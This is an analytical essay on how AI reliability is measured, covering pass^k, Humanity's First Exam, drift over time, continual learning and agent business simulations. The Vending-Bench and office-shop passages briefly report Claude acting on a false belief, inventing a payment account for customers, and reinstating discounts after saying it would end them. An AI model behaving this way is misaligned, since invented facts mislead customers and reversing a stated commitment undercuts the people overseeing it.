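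Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run n trials and count the successes, c. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all sets of k trials that contain no failure, or C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). For example, if a model gets five of six trials right, 5 of the 15 sets of four contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 is 33%, and its estimated pass@4 is 100%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

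*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pass^k measure. It tested agents, which are systems that use software tools over many steps, on simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train such agents, still uses the measure and lists 115 tasks in the retail part, such as returns, exchanges and changes of address. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the *τ-bench* tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. An airline or a shop that handles the same request thousands of times would care about the lower figure.

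### Humanity's First Exam

τ-bench tasks are long and full of rules, so a failure may only mean that the task was hard. Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, applies pass^k to questions that people find easy.

The exam grew out of familiar social media posts showing newly released models failing at absurdly simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues collected these posts from X and Reddit, expanded them into a pilot set of 500 prompts, and sorted the prompts into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or obeying an instruction about format. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each testing one ability. A seed had to be simple to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

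Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed only if at least one model in a calibration panel made at least one error on it. The panel consisted of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and each model tried every candidate seed four times. This produced 321 seeds in May and June 2026. The final exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, with each family built from one seed, and covers 20 of the abilities.

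Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One public prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The 18 models answered every prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 out of 16. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

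The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% of single attempts right and a family score of 92.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest family score of the five, at 80.5%. Outside the top five, Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

A model fails a family if any of 16 answers is wrong. The best model, Astra, failed about one family in thirteen but got only about one answer in 45 wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) mistakenly reports the family failure rate as the share of easy questions the model gets wrong.

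Kelly and colleagues also report a "Family Reliability Gap", which is family pass@4 minus family pass^4 and ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. For the 12 models in their summary chart, family pass@4 is between 98.5% and 100%, so the gap is close to 100% minus family pass^4 and adds little to that score.

### Where the errors fall

If every answer had the same 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers right in 0.97¹⁶ of the families, or about 61%. At 97.8%, Astra would do so in 70%. The actual scores of 85.8% and 92.4% are much higher, so the errors must cluster in particular families, with the models almost perfect on the rest.

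The same figures give the average size of the clusters. At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.48 errors per family (3% of 16). Only 14.2% of families contain any errors, so those families average about 3.4 errors each. For Astra, the average is 4.6.

Clustering can arise because a model lacks the ability to answer certain questions and fails them every time, or because it is prone to lapses on them and answers correctly on some attempts. The next table shows how the family score would differ between the two cases for an imaginary model with 97% accuracy.

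| Where the errors fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Every answer has the same 3% risk | 61% |
| 32 questions right half the time, each in a different family | 78% |
| 32 questions right half the time, two to a family | 88% |
| 16 questions always wrong, each in a different family | 88% |
| 16 questions always wrong, four to a family | 97% |

Two of these patterns give the same 88%, one through lapses alone and the other through missing ability alone. A family score by itself therefore can't identify the cause, but it can sometimes rule one out. If a model's errors were all permanent, each question it couldn't answer would make it lose at most one family, so with 4% of questions always wrong, it would lose at most 16% of families. Carbon got at most about 4% of single answers wrong but lost 19.5% of families, so at least some of its errors must be lapses. Astra got 2.2% wrong and lost 7.6%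 of families, which is below the limit of 8.8%, so its errors could all be permanent.

The top five models' perfect family pass@4 may not rule out missing ability. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. If one success anywhere in a family is enough, a model could score 100% while getting one of the four variants wrong every time.

We have to look at each question to separate the causes. Even then, six answers give only a rough estimate, because a model that is right 90% of the time on a question has about an even chance of getting it right six times in a row.

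The difference matters in practice because repetition corrects lapses but not missing abilities. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, taking the majority answer of five attempts raises that to 94%. If it is right 20% of the time and otherwise keeps giving the same wrong answer, the majority is right only 6% of the time. For the consistency argument, only lapses show that the model performs inconsistently from one attempt to the next. A question it always fails is instead an example of jaggedness, like a weak domain but much narrower.

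A model that always fails one variant and always passes the other three is harder to classify. It seems wrong to say that it can't count objects, because it counted them in three of the pictures. It also seems wrong to say that it can, if that means it can count any simple objects it is shown. This problem rarely arises with people, because someone who can count the mugs in one clear photograph can usually count them in the next.

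### Pictures and longer reasoning

Most of the clusters involve images. Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) that 316 prompts include an image and 228 are text only. Visual perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%.

Since 58% of the prompts include an image, we would expect most errors to occur on those prompts even if images made them no harder. But if 73% of errors are visual, the error rate on image prompts must be at least about twice the rate on text prompts. The same models would have scored higher on an exam with fewer images, so the overall score depends on the mix of prompts, just as a general intelligence score depends on the choice of domains.

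Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much they do. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can catch a slip in a calculation by reasoning, but can't recover a detail it never extracted from the picture. Haznitrama and colleagues' box-opening test fits this explanation, since GPT-5 went from mediocre to almost perfect once a text description accompanied the image.

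So the remaining visual errors look more like missing ability than carelessness, although the missing ability is seeing small details rather than thinking about them. Whether such errors count against general intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues give visual processing a tenth of their score. Under a definition based on office work, misread charts and forms would count, but misread neon signs might not. Kelly and colleagues also tested the models without letting them run code, which might have allowed them to enlarge part of a picture and look again. The result therefore describes the model on its own, as they intended, and may not apply to the product people use.

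### The questions that got in

Kelly and colleagues left out any question that all five models in the calibration panel got right on all four attempts. This makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating how often models fail at easy things. The share of easy task families in general on which the best models are unreliable must be lower than the 14% suggested by the 85.8%, perhaps much lower.

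Still, a seed needed only one error in the panel's 20 attempts to pass the filter. If every attempt had a 3% chance of failing, 46% of seeds would pass by chance alone (1 − 0.97²⁰). Some questions in the exam may therefore not be especially hard for models.

The panel may also have affected the ranking. It had two Google models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that exposed weaknesses in Google or Anthropic models had more chances to be included in the exam. If newer models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. The effect could be small, and it would be easy to check by rescoring the models on seeds that only one company's panel members failed.

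In Google's announcement of the exam, Kelly and colleagues say that models have made "significant progress" on it in the last six months. Six months before the launch, the team was choosing seeds that the models of that time got wrong. Those models were bound to do badly on the exam, as the models of 2024 were on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of their errors were also chance lapses that the same model might not have repeated. Part of the progress therefore comes from this selection, but a real improvement seems likely too, since the best current models get almost everything right on a single attempt. If progress continues at a similar pace, the present scores will soon be out of date.

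The public can see only 112 of the prompts, which reduces the risk of contamination.

### Marking errors and human errors

Software marked the exam's nearly 59,000 answers, which came from 18 models answering 544 prompts six times each. Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to questions with objectively gradable text answers, which makes automated marking more accurate. But a measure that requires 16 correct answers greatly magnifies any remaining marking errors. If a model never made a mistake, but the software wrongly rejected one correct answer in 200 at random, the model's family score would be 0.995¹⁶, or 92.3%, almost exactly Astra's score.

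A mistake in the answer key would lower a score even more, because a model that answers correctly would fail that question every time and lose the whole family. Astra lost the equivalent of about ten families, so three or four wrong keys or ambiguous pictures would explain a good part of its shortfall. Human raters checked the seeds, and Faisal reports that at least three out of four raters answered every seed in the final exam correctly. Errors in those keys are therefore unlikely, but the seeds are only a quarter of the prompts.

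The main evidence that people find the exam easy also comes from the raters, who averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average comes from the answers used to select the seeds, it could not have been below 75%, so it probably overstates how well new raters would do. Even so, it is lower than the 96% to 98% that the top models scored on a single attempt. The comparison is rough, because the raters' average covers only the seeds, while the models' scores also cover the variants. But it does not suggest that people are more accurate than the best models on these questions.

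People might still be more reliable than models at getting the same task right every time. A rater who misreads a question may never make that mistake again, while a model may fail on the same picture every time. If a person's errors were spread evenly at 9.2%, she would complete only 21% of families. Her errors would surely cluster too, so she would do better, but one answer per question can't show how much better. Finding out would require giving the same people all four variants several times, far enough apart that they don't remember their answers.

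The exam shows that the best models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions, and that their failures concentrate on particular questions, often ones with pictures. It doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people, so the consistency argument still needs a proper comparison with people.

### Does reliability rise with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how reliability has changed over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models worked as agents on the airline part of the τ-bench benchmark and on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files.

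Their account of reliability comes from aviation, nuclear power and carmaking, and it has four dimensions, which they divide into 12 measures.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same results, similar steps and similar costs when a task is repeated | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Holding up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, tools that failed 20% of the time |
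| Predictability | Confidence that matches actual success | Agents rated their own confidence after each task |
| Safety | Few violations of the rules, and mild ones | A language model judged the record of each task |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging over many harmless runs could hide a rare disaster.

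They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well but had more trouble with reworded instructions, which is odd because rewording doesn't obstruct a task the way a broken tool does. Recent models were better at judging their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

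Consistency of outcomes, the part closest to pass^k, remained low. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it, while one that succeeds in four scores 0.36 and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. But an agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, even though its pass^5 is zero.

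This helps to explain why smaller models were, surprisingly, often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. On Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, the weakest models had by far the lowest family scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another reason may be that smaller models fail more tasks on every attempt, which raises their consistency but would lower their pass^k.

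Outcome consistency can fall when a system improves. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its outcome consistency is 1. A new version succeeds 40% of the time on each task the old one failed, and still always succeeds on the rest. Its accuracy rises to 70%, but its consistency falls to 0.52, even though it does no worse on any task. A user who can check the answers is much better off. pass^5 barely moves, from 50% to 50.5%, because an agent with a 40% chance of success almost never succeeds five times in a row. If models usually acquire new abilities gradually, reliability will lag behind accuracy for a while, whichever measure one uses.

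Other features of the study may understate recent progress. Two-thirds of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. This matters to a company that has to audit its agents or budget for them, but solving a problem in a new way doesn't make someone less intelligent. The study may also be biased against newer models. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, though repeated runs still differed because of hardware rounding and changes in server load. Reasoning models, which are mostly newer, don't offer that control, so they ran with their normal settings. The extra randomness could have made them look less consistent than older models. Even so, the researchers found reasoning models generally more reliable.

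The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, because an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50. Accuracy and predictability both looked better on the clean tasks, because faulty answer keys had marked some correct solutions wrong and made the agents seem overconfident.

Even with these reservations, the study is good evidence that agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Two agents may both succeed on 60% of tasks, one by always completing the same 60% and the other by having a 60% chance on each. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the first can be fixed or restricted to the tasks it handles, while the second is hard to trust with anything. They concede that the distinction disappears at 100% accuracy, when an agent must also be perfectly consistent. The best models are close to 100% on easy questions with short answers but seem far from it on agentic work.

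Evidence from newer models supports this. ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests agents on personal tasks that involve emails, calendars, receipts and attempted scams. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, citing a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with a 79% chance of completing each task in a given run would also fall just short of half (0.79³ ≈ 0.49), so the result may be less bad than it sounds.

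Here too, the agents failed some tasks far more often than others. They overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases, but failed to recognise and hide a confidential bank token in only 18.6%. Because these rates combine results from several agents, they don't show whether each agent fails the same tasks every time or whether some agents always fail where others always succeed.

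## Staying the same, and learning, over days and months

Repeated attempts in one sitting show how reliable a system is on that occasion. People who want consistency over time may mean that a system should get the same score next month as today, that it should remember what a user taught it last week, or that it should keep one piece of work, such as running a shop, on course for months. These goals can conflict, because learning from its work ought to change a system's score, and never learning is an easy way to keep the score the same.

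### The same score on another day

Psychologists check a test by giving it to the same people twice, days or weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores is called test-retest reliability. A correlation near 1 means that people's scores stayed in about the same position relative to each other, but it would not reveal a change that affected everyone equally, such as a gain of five points from practice. This correlation requires a group of test-takers, so for a single AI system researchers instead compare its score from day to day or count how many of its answers changed. They also have to allow for chance, which shifts the score slightly even if the system hasn't changed.

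*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models about 105 short everyday tests, such as naming a bird from a photo or counting the clothes in a closet. The researchers repeated the tests during the second half of August 2026, daily for most models and less often for the expensive ones. No model steadily improved or declined, but scores moved enough to change the rankings. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lower on 23 and 26 August.

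Chance could easily explain that reversal. Each model had only one attempt at each test per run, and these two averaged 73% and 72%. If a model had the same 72% chance of passing every test, its score on 105 tests would have a standard error of 4.4 points. The true figure is lower, because a model always passes some tests and always fails others, but even a small error could reverse a one-point gap. Two DeepSeek models fluctuated most. They could not process images and took only about 35 of the tests, so chance affected their scores more.

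Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly cycles in how well a model performs. They asked one fixed version of GPT-4o the same question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, describes two batteries and two bulbs and asks which of four statements are correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it rightly accepted or rejected. Its 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 out of 1, with no upward or downward trend.

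The researchers then used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves stood out, with lengths from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret two of them, at 21 and 31 hours, as a daily rhythm that changes over the week, though none was exactly 24 hours. By their calculation, the six waves account for 20.3% of the variation in the ten-answer averages and can move the score by 0.139 between the highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers may reduce computation when their servers are busy, which would lower quality somewhat, but they did not test this explanation.

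The study's published figures give reason to doubt that the rhythm is so large. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or about 0.082. The strength of the six waves and the share of variation attributed to them imply that the averages actually had a standard deviation of about 0.083. Chance alone would produce nearly all of that variation, which is hard to reconcile with a rhythm that accounts for a fifth of it. The analysis also tested 87 wavelengths, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so four or five would be expected to look significant even if there were no rhythm. The study is therefore weak evidence for a large rhythm, though a small one may exist.

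Other repeated measurements mostly found stable scores. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a physics data-analysis task for five days. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but its average results hardly changed. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) covered a longer period, giving the same dated version of GPT-5.4 the same 164 programming tasks in spring and in August 2026. The model succeeded on 93% of the tasks the first time and 92% the second, and its result was the same both times on 160 of them.

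A model's average score can stay the same while its individual answers change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical questions about moral dilemmas after days or weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only 85.6%, even though Luna's average position on the dilemmas did not measurably change. Random sampling probably caused the variation in Luna's answers, in which case they would also have varied within a single afternoon.

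Tschisgale and Wulff note that human attention and judgement also vary with the time of day and with fatigue, so a daily rhythm in a model's performance, even if real, would not show that the model lacks an intelligence people have.

### When the provider changes the system

Larger changes can occur when a provider updates its product. The classic study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would get, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told *Scientific American* ("Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time") that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse.

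Critics objected that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a model acquires its abilities during a long and expensive initial training, which the developer doesn't repeat. Cheaper fine-tuning afterwards changes how the model responds. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. On that evidence, both versions were guessing, but they guessed differently.

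The percentages above come from a revised version of the study, which included 500 composites and still found the fall in accuracy. The two results are compatible because the critics used only composites with no prime factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. More than four-fifths of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could apparently identify many of these easy cases. It also followed an instruction to reason step by step, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction and usually just answered "No".

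The fall therefore looks more like a change in how the model follows instructions than a loss of arithmetic ability, although neither group showed that the June version could still work through the steps. The critics accept that this distinction may not help users, since a method that worked in March could stop working in June.

Those models are no longer current, but it is still unclear what counts as the same system after an update, and one product name can cover several versions. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials, at intervals over 18 months. GPT-4's error stayed within 9% of its average, but GPT-4o's departed from its average by as much as 43%, which the researchers trace to a change in OpenAI's service on 20 November 2024.

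Specifying a dated version prevents some of these surprises but not all. Anthropic says it does not change the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the configuration behind an existing model identifier, though the software that delivers the model's answers can change. The moral-dilemma study compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same identifier. The effect of answer order on its choices roughly halved, while another bias stayed the same to three decimal places. At the low-effort setting, the model reasoned before answering on 59% of attempts in June and on none in August. The halving was measured on only 11 groups of questions, so its size is uncertain, but two larger comparisons found similar drops.

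Models offered under the same name may behave differently even on the same day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that regularly queries hosted models, compares their answers with an earlier baseline and flags changes. It also compares companies that offer nominally the same model.

What should be tested for consistency depends on the claim. A claim that a model has an ability is about one set of weights with stated settings, so the fall in GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 is a difference between two systems, not inconsistency in one. But a company deciding whether it can rely on a product has to count every version released under that name, so for the company the same fall is a serious inconsistency.

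### What a model keeps from yesterday

Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills from experience after initial training. In a talk reported in NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums, Says Demis Hassabis*, the Google DeepMind chief executive named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as three things current systems lack. He said most models are effectively frozen once training ends.

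A model's weights determine how it turns input into output, and they normally stay fixed after release. During a conversation, the model can use anything in the text so far, so a user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then play it with the model. But this doesn't change the weights, so neither the rules nor any improvement from practice carries over to a new conversation without that text.

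Developers could keep adjusting a model's weights, but training on new material can damage older skills, and a model that learned from every user would also learn from mistaken and malicious ones. Products therefore usually store text outside the model. A program saves notes, documents or past conversations, searches them when a new task begins, and adds the relevant parts to the input. Coding agents often keep a file of instructions and lessons that they read at the start of each session. Developers also release new versions trained on newer material, so a series of models can learn over months even though no single model does.

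This external memory can supply facts, preferences and written procedures. It is worse at supplying skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which customers are bluffing. It helps only if the agent records what will matter later, finds it again and notices when it is out of date.

### Reynolds's case for testing over time

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a test of general intelligence has to last longer than one sitting.

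1. General intelligence is a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them together when something disturbs them.
2. A test taken in one sitting measures the abilities but not the mechanisms.
3. So such a test can't distinguish durable abilities from brittle ones, and can't establish general intelligence.

The opening premise is based on the homeostatic property cluster, an idea from the philosophy of science. Biological species are the standard example. Members of a species share many traits because ancestry and interbreeding keep those traits together, although no single trait is essential and the boundaries between species are fuzzy. Reynolds thinks intelligence is similar. When stress weakens someone's working memory, for example, they can direct their attention more carefully or rely on what they already know.

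This account of why human abilities go together is plausible but not established. It also makes general intelligence a matter of degree, so a system without one of the mechanisms would be a weaker example of it but might still have some.

To support the claim about single sittings, Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow. That could happen if today's score depended on something in the conversation. But a model with fixed weights starts every new conversation in the same state, so a day's delay can't make it forget how to reason. GPT-5.4's programming results barely changed in three months. Reynolds's premise is much stronger for anything a user taught the model after its training, which would be missing from a new conversation the next day.

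Reynolds predicts that after a 72-hour delay, models that retain little of what people teach them should decline more on new reasoning problems than models that retain a lot. If they don't, he accepts that his account is wrong about the link between retention and reasoning. The prediction will probably fail for models with fixed weights. Reynolds did not test any system, and all the scores in his paper are illustrative.

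### Two additions to a test battery

Reynolds suggests adding two things to batteries such as the ten-domain one by Hendrycks and colleagues. One is a set of unequal weights for the domains, because he thinks some abilities matter more to the cluster than others. The weight of domain i is

wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ

where gᵢ reflects how closely the ability tracks the general factor in people, and sᵢ reflects a judgement about how many other abilities depend on it. Each set of values adds up to 1. Reynolds would vary λ from 0.6 to 0.9 and report how much the total changes.

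He objects to equal weights partly because a system with no lasting memory loses only ten points out of 100. But his example weights, which give 7% to memory storage and 14% to reasoning, reduce that loss to seven points. With those weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 64%, even though it scored zero on memory storage.

His other addition deals with persistence more directly. It consists of three indices, each running from 0 to 1.

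| Index | What the tester does | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile stability | Repeats the battery after a delay, without some tools, or with reworded questions | (1 + r)/2, where r is the average correlation between the original and later domain scores |
| Durable learning | Teaches new material, then retests it in fresh sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and 7 days | The average of each later score divided by the score just after teaching, capped at 1 |
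| Error decay | Allows about five attempts at a hard task, with brief feedback | The share of errors removed, multiplied by 1 minus the share of the changes that made things worse |

Profile stability measures whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses. If every score halved, the correlation between the old and new scores would still be perfect, so Reynolds would report the change in level alongside it. Small chance changes could also give a very even system a low stability score, because it has almost no pattern of strengths and weaknesses to correlate.

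Durable learning is the most useful of the three indices because ordinary exams don't test it at all. Reynolds combines the indices with a geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.54. If the lowest score were zero, the result would be about 0.01, because he replaces zeros with one millionth. A model with fixed weights could therefore score close to zero overall, however stable and self-correcting it was.

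That result depends on a rule excluding tools, notes and earlier conversations from the later sessions. Reynolds allows that external aids can extend a real ability, as notebooks do for people. He would test for this by gradually removing the aids. A system whose retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% and then 65% has an ability that the aids improve, while one whose score falls from 80% to 45% and then 20% depends on them.

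It makes sense to test a system without its search engine, which could go offline. It is harder to justify removing a memory store that is a permanent part of the product. A person would also fail a memory test if the examiner removed the part of the brain that stores new memories. Testing the system with and without its store would show what the whole product retains and what the model retains on its own.

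### Running a business for months

Running a shop is a good test of sustained work, because most steps are easy but a mistake can affect everything that follows. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated vending machine. A model has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. A full run involves more than 20 million tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed.

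Claude's shortest run shows how a collapse develops. The model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so it could not stock the machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, emailed an executive team about an impending business failure, and then announced that the business had closed. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued, and the model protested in an emergency message that the charges were unauthorised.

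The original mistake was trivial, and checking the delivery would have corrected it. But a model's earlier messages become part of its input, so each new message built on the false belief. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and when the record of a run became too long for the model's input, so more memory alone probably would not have prevented them. An agent with a 1% chance each day of making a mistake it never recovers from has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 days (0.99¹⁰⁰). Noticing and correcting mistakes therefore matters more as the work gets longer.

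In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. By Anthropic's account, the shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee questioned its generous staff discounts, Claude said it would end them, but began offering them again within days. Anthropic thought that better instructions and tools would fix many of the problems.

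Both trials used models that are now old, but newer ones still have difficulty with long simulations. In *AutoVend*, a benchmark from October 2026, agents manage a network of vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed set of stock-control rules. Such rules suit this job very well and might beat many people too, so the result shows that most of the agents managed poorly, but not that they did worse than an ordinary person would.

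### Amnesia

A defender of current systems could accept all this and reply that people with amnesia are still intelligent. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, who had brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, at age 27. Afterwards he could hardly form any lasting memories of facts or events, and researchers who had worked with him for years had to keep reintroducing themselves. But he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he scored above average on an intelligence test. He would have scored close to zero for new facts on Reynolds's durable-learning index, which suggests that such a low score doesn't rule out general intelligence.

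The comparison isn't exact. Molaison still improved with practice at some physical skills, such as tracing a star while looking in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve even in that way. Molaison had also learned normally for 27 years before the operation, but a model's training plays a similar role by supplying the knowledge and skills the model later uses. Lasting learning may be necessary to become intelligent but not to remain intelligent.

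So the reply works against the claim that a system must keep learning to be intelligent, but it doesn't show that a system without lasting memory can do what people can do, which most definitions of AGI require. Molaison depended on other people's care for the rest of his life and could not have run a shop alone. Many people with amnesia use notebooks to manage part of their daily lives, and a test lasting several days, such as the one Andrew Ng has proposed, could show how much an agent's notes help it.

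## From the exam to other settings

Jobs such as running a shop differ from exams in more than length. A GPQA question about a chemical reaction states the problem, is worded to have a single meaning, and contains everything the candidate needs and little else. A chemist whose product has come out impure has to notice that there is a problem and work out what kind it is, and her manager may have asked only for "better batches". She may have to run another test or search through old laboratory notes that are mostly irrelevant. She also depends on a supplier, a technician and a customer, each of whom knows something she doesn't. Since there is no answer key, other people judge her work, and they may disagree or find a flaw only months later.

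An exam therefore removes five parts of a task: finding the problem, interpreting unclear instructions, getting missing information, dealing with other people, and satisfying a judge who has no answer key. These parts and the available tools make up the task's setting. Several newer tests restore some of the five, so they give some idea of how much of an exam-taker's ability carries over to other settings.

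### The same puzzles with a better memory

The smallest change of setting keeps the task the same and changes only the harness, which controls how much of its earlier work a model can access.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player tries an action, sees what changes on the screen, and has to infer the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities required: exploring, modelling how the game behaves, setting goals from sparse rewards, and planning. The games therefore restore two of the missing parts, finding the problem and obtaining the information.

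The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so it is not the share of games solved. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. This baseline is stricter than an average person's performance because it excludes people who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

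OpenAI wrote that article to explain why one of its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Sol could see a list of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

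In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on non-public games with two harnesses. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness adds OpenAI's two memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
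| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra was the same model in every run, so the difference between the columns can't come from its training. Extra reasoning helped a great deal when the harness discarded it, but hardly at all when the harness preserved it. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its notes, which survive to the next turn. Lost reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the memory features still added more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, when there should be little to preserve.

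A person playing under the standard conditions would have to hand the game to a stranger after every move, along with a page of notes. ARC Prize's human testers remembered what they had been thinking, so the higher score is the better comparison with people. Astra also had the memory features when it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and a person who wrote good enough notes probably could.

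Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

A harness can also supply more than memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 using its own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% on the standard one. The result is self-reported and unverified. If designers build their knowledge of the games into the harness, the score partly reflects that knowledge, and Chollet's objection to skill that comes from built-in knowledge applies here too.

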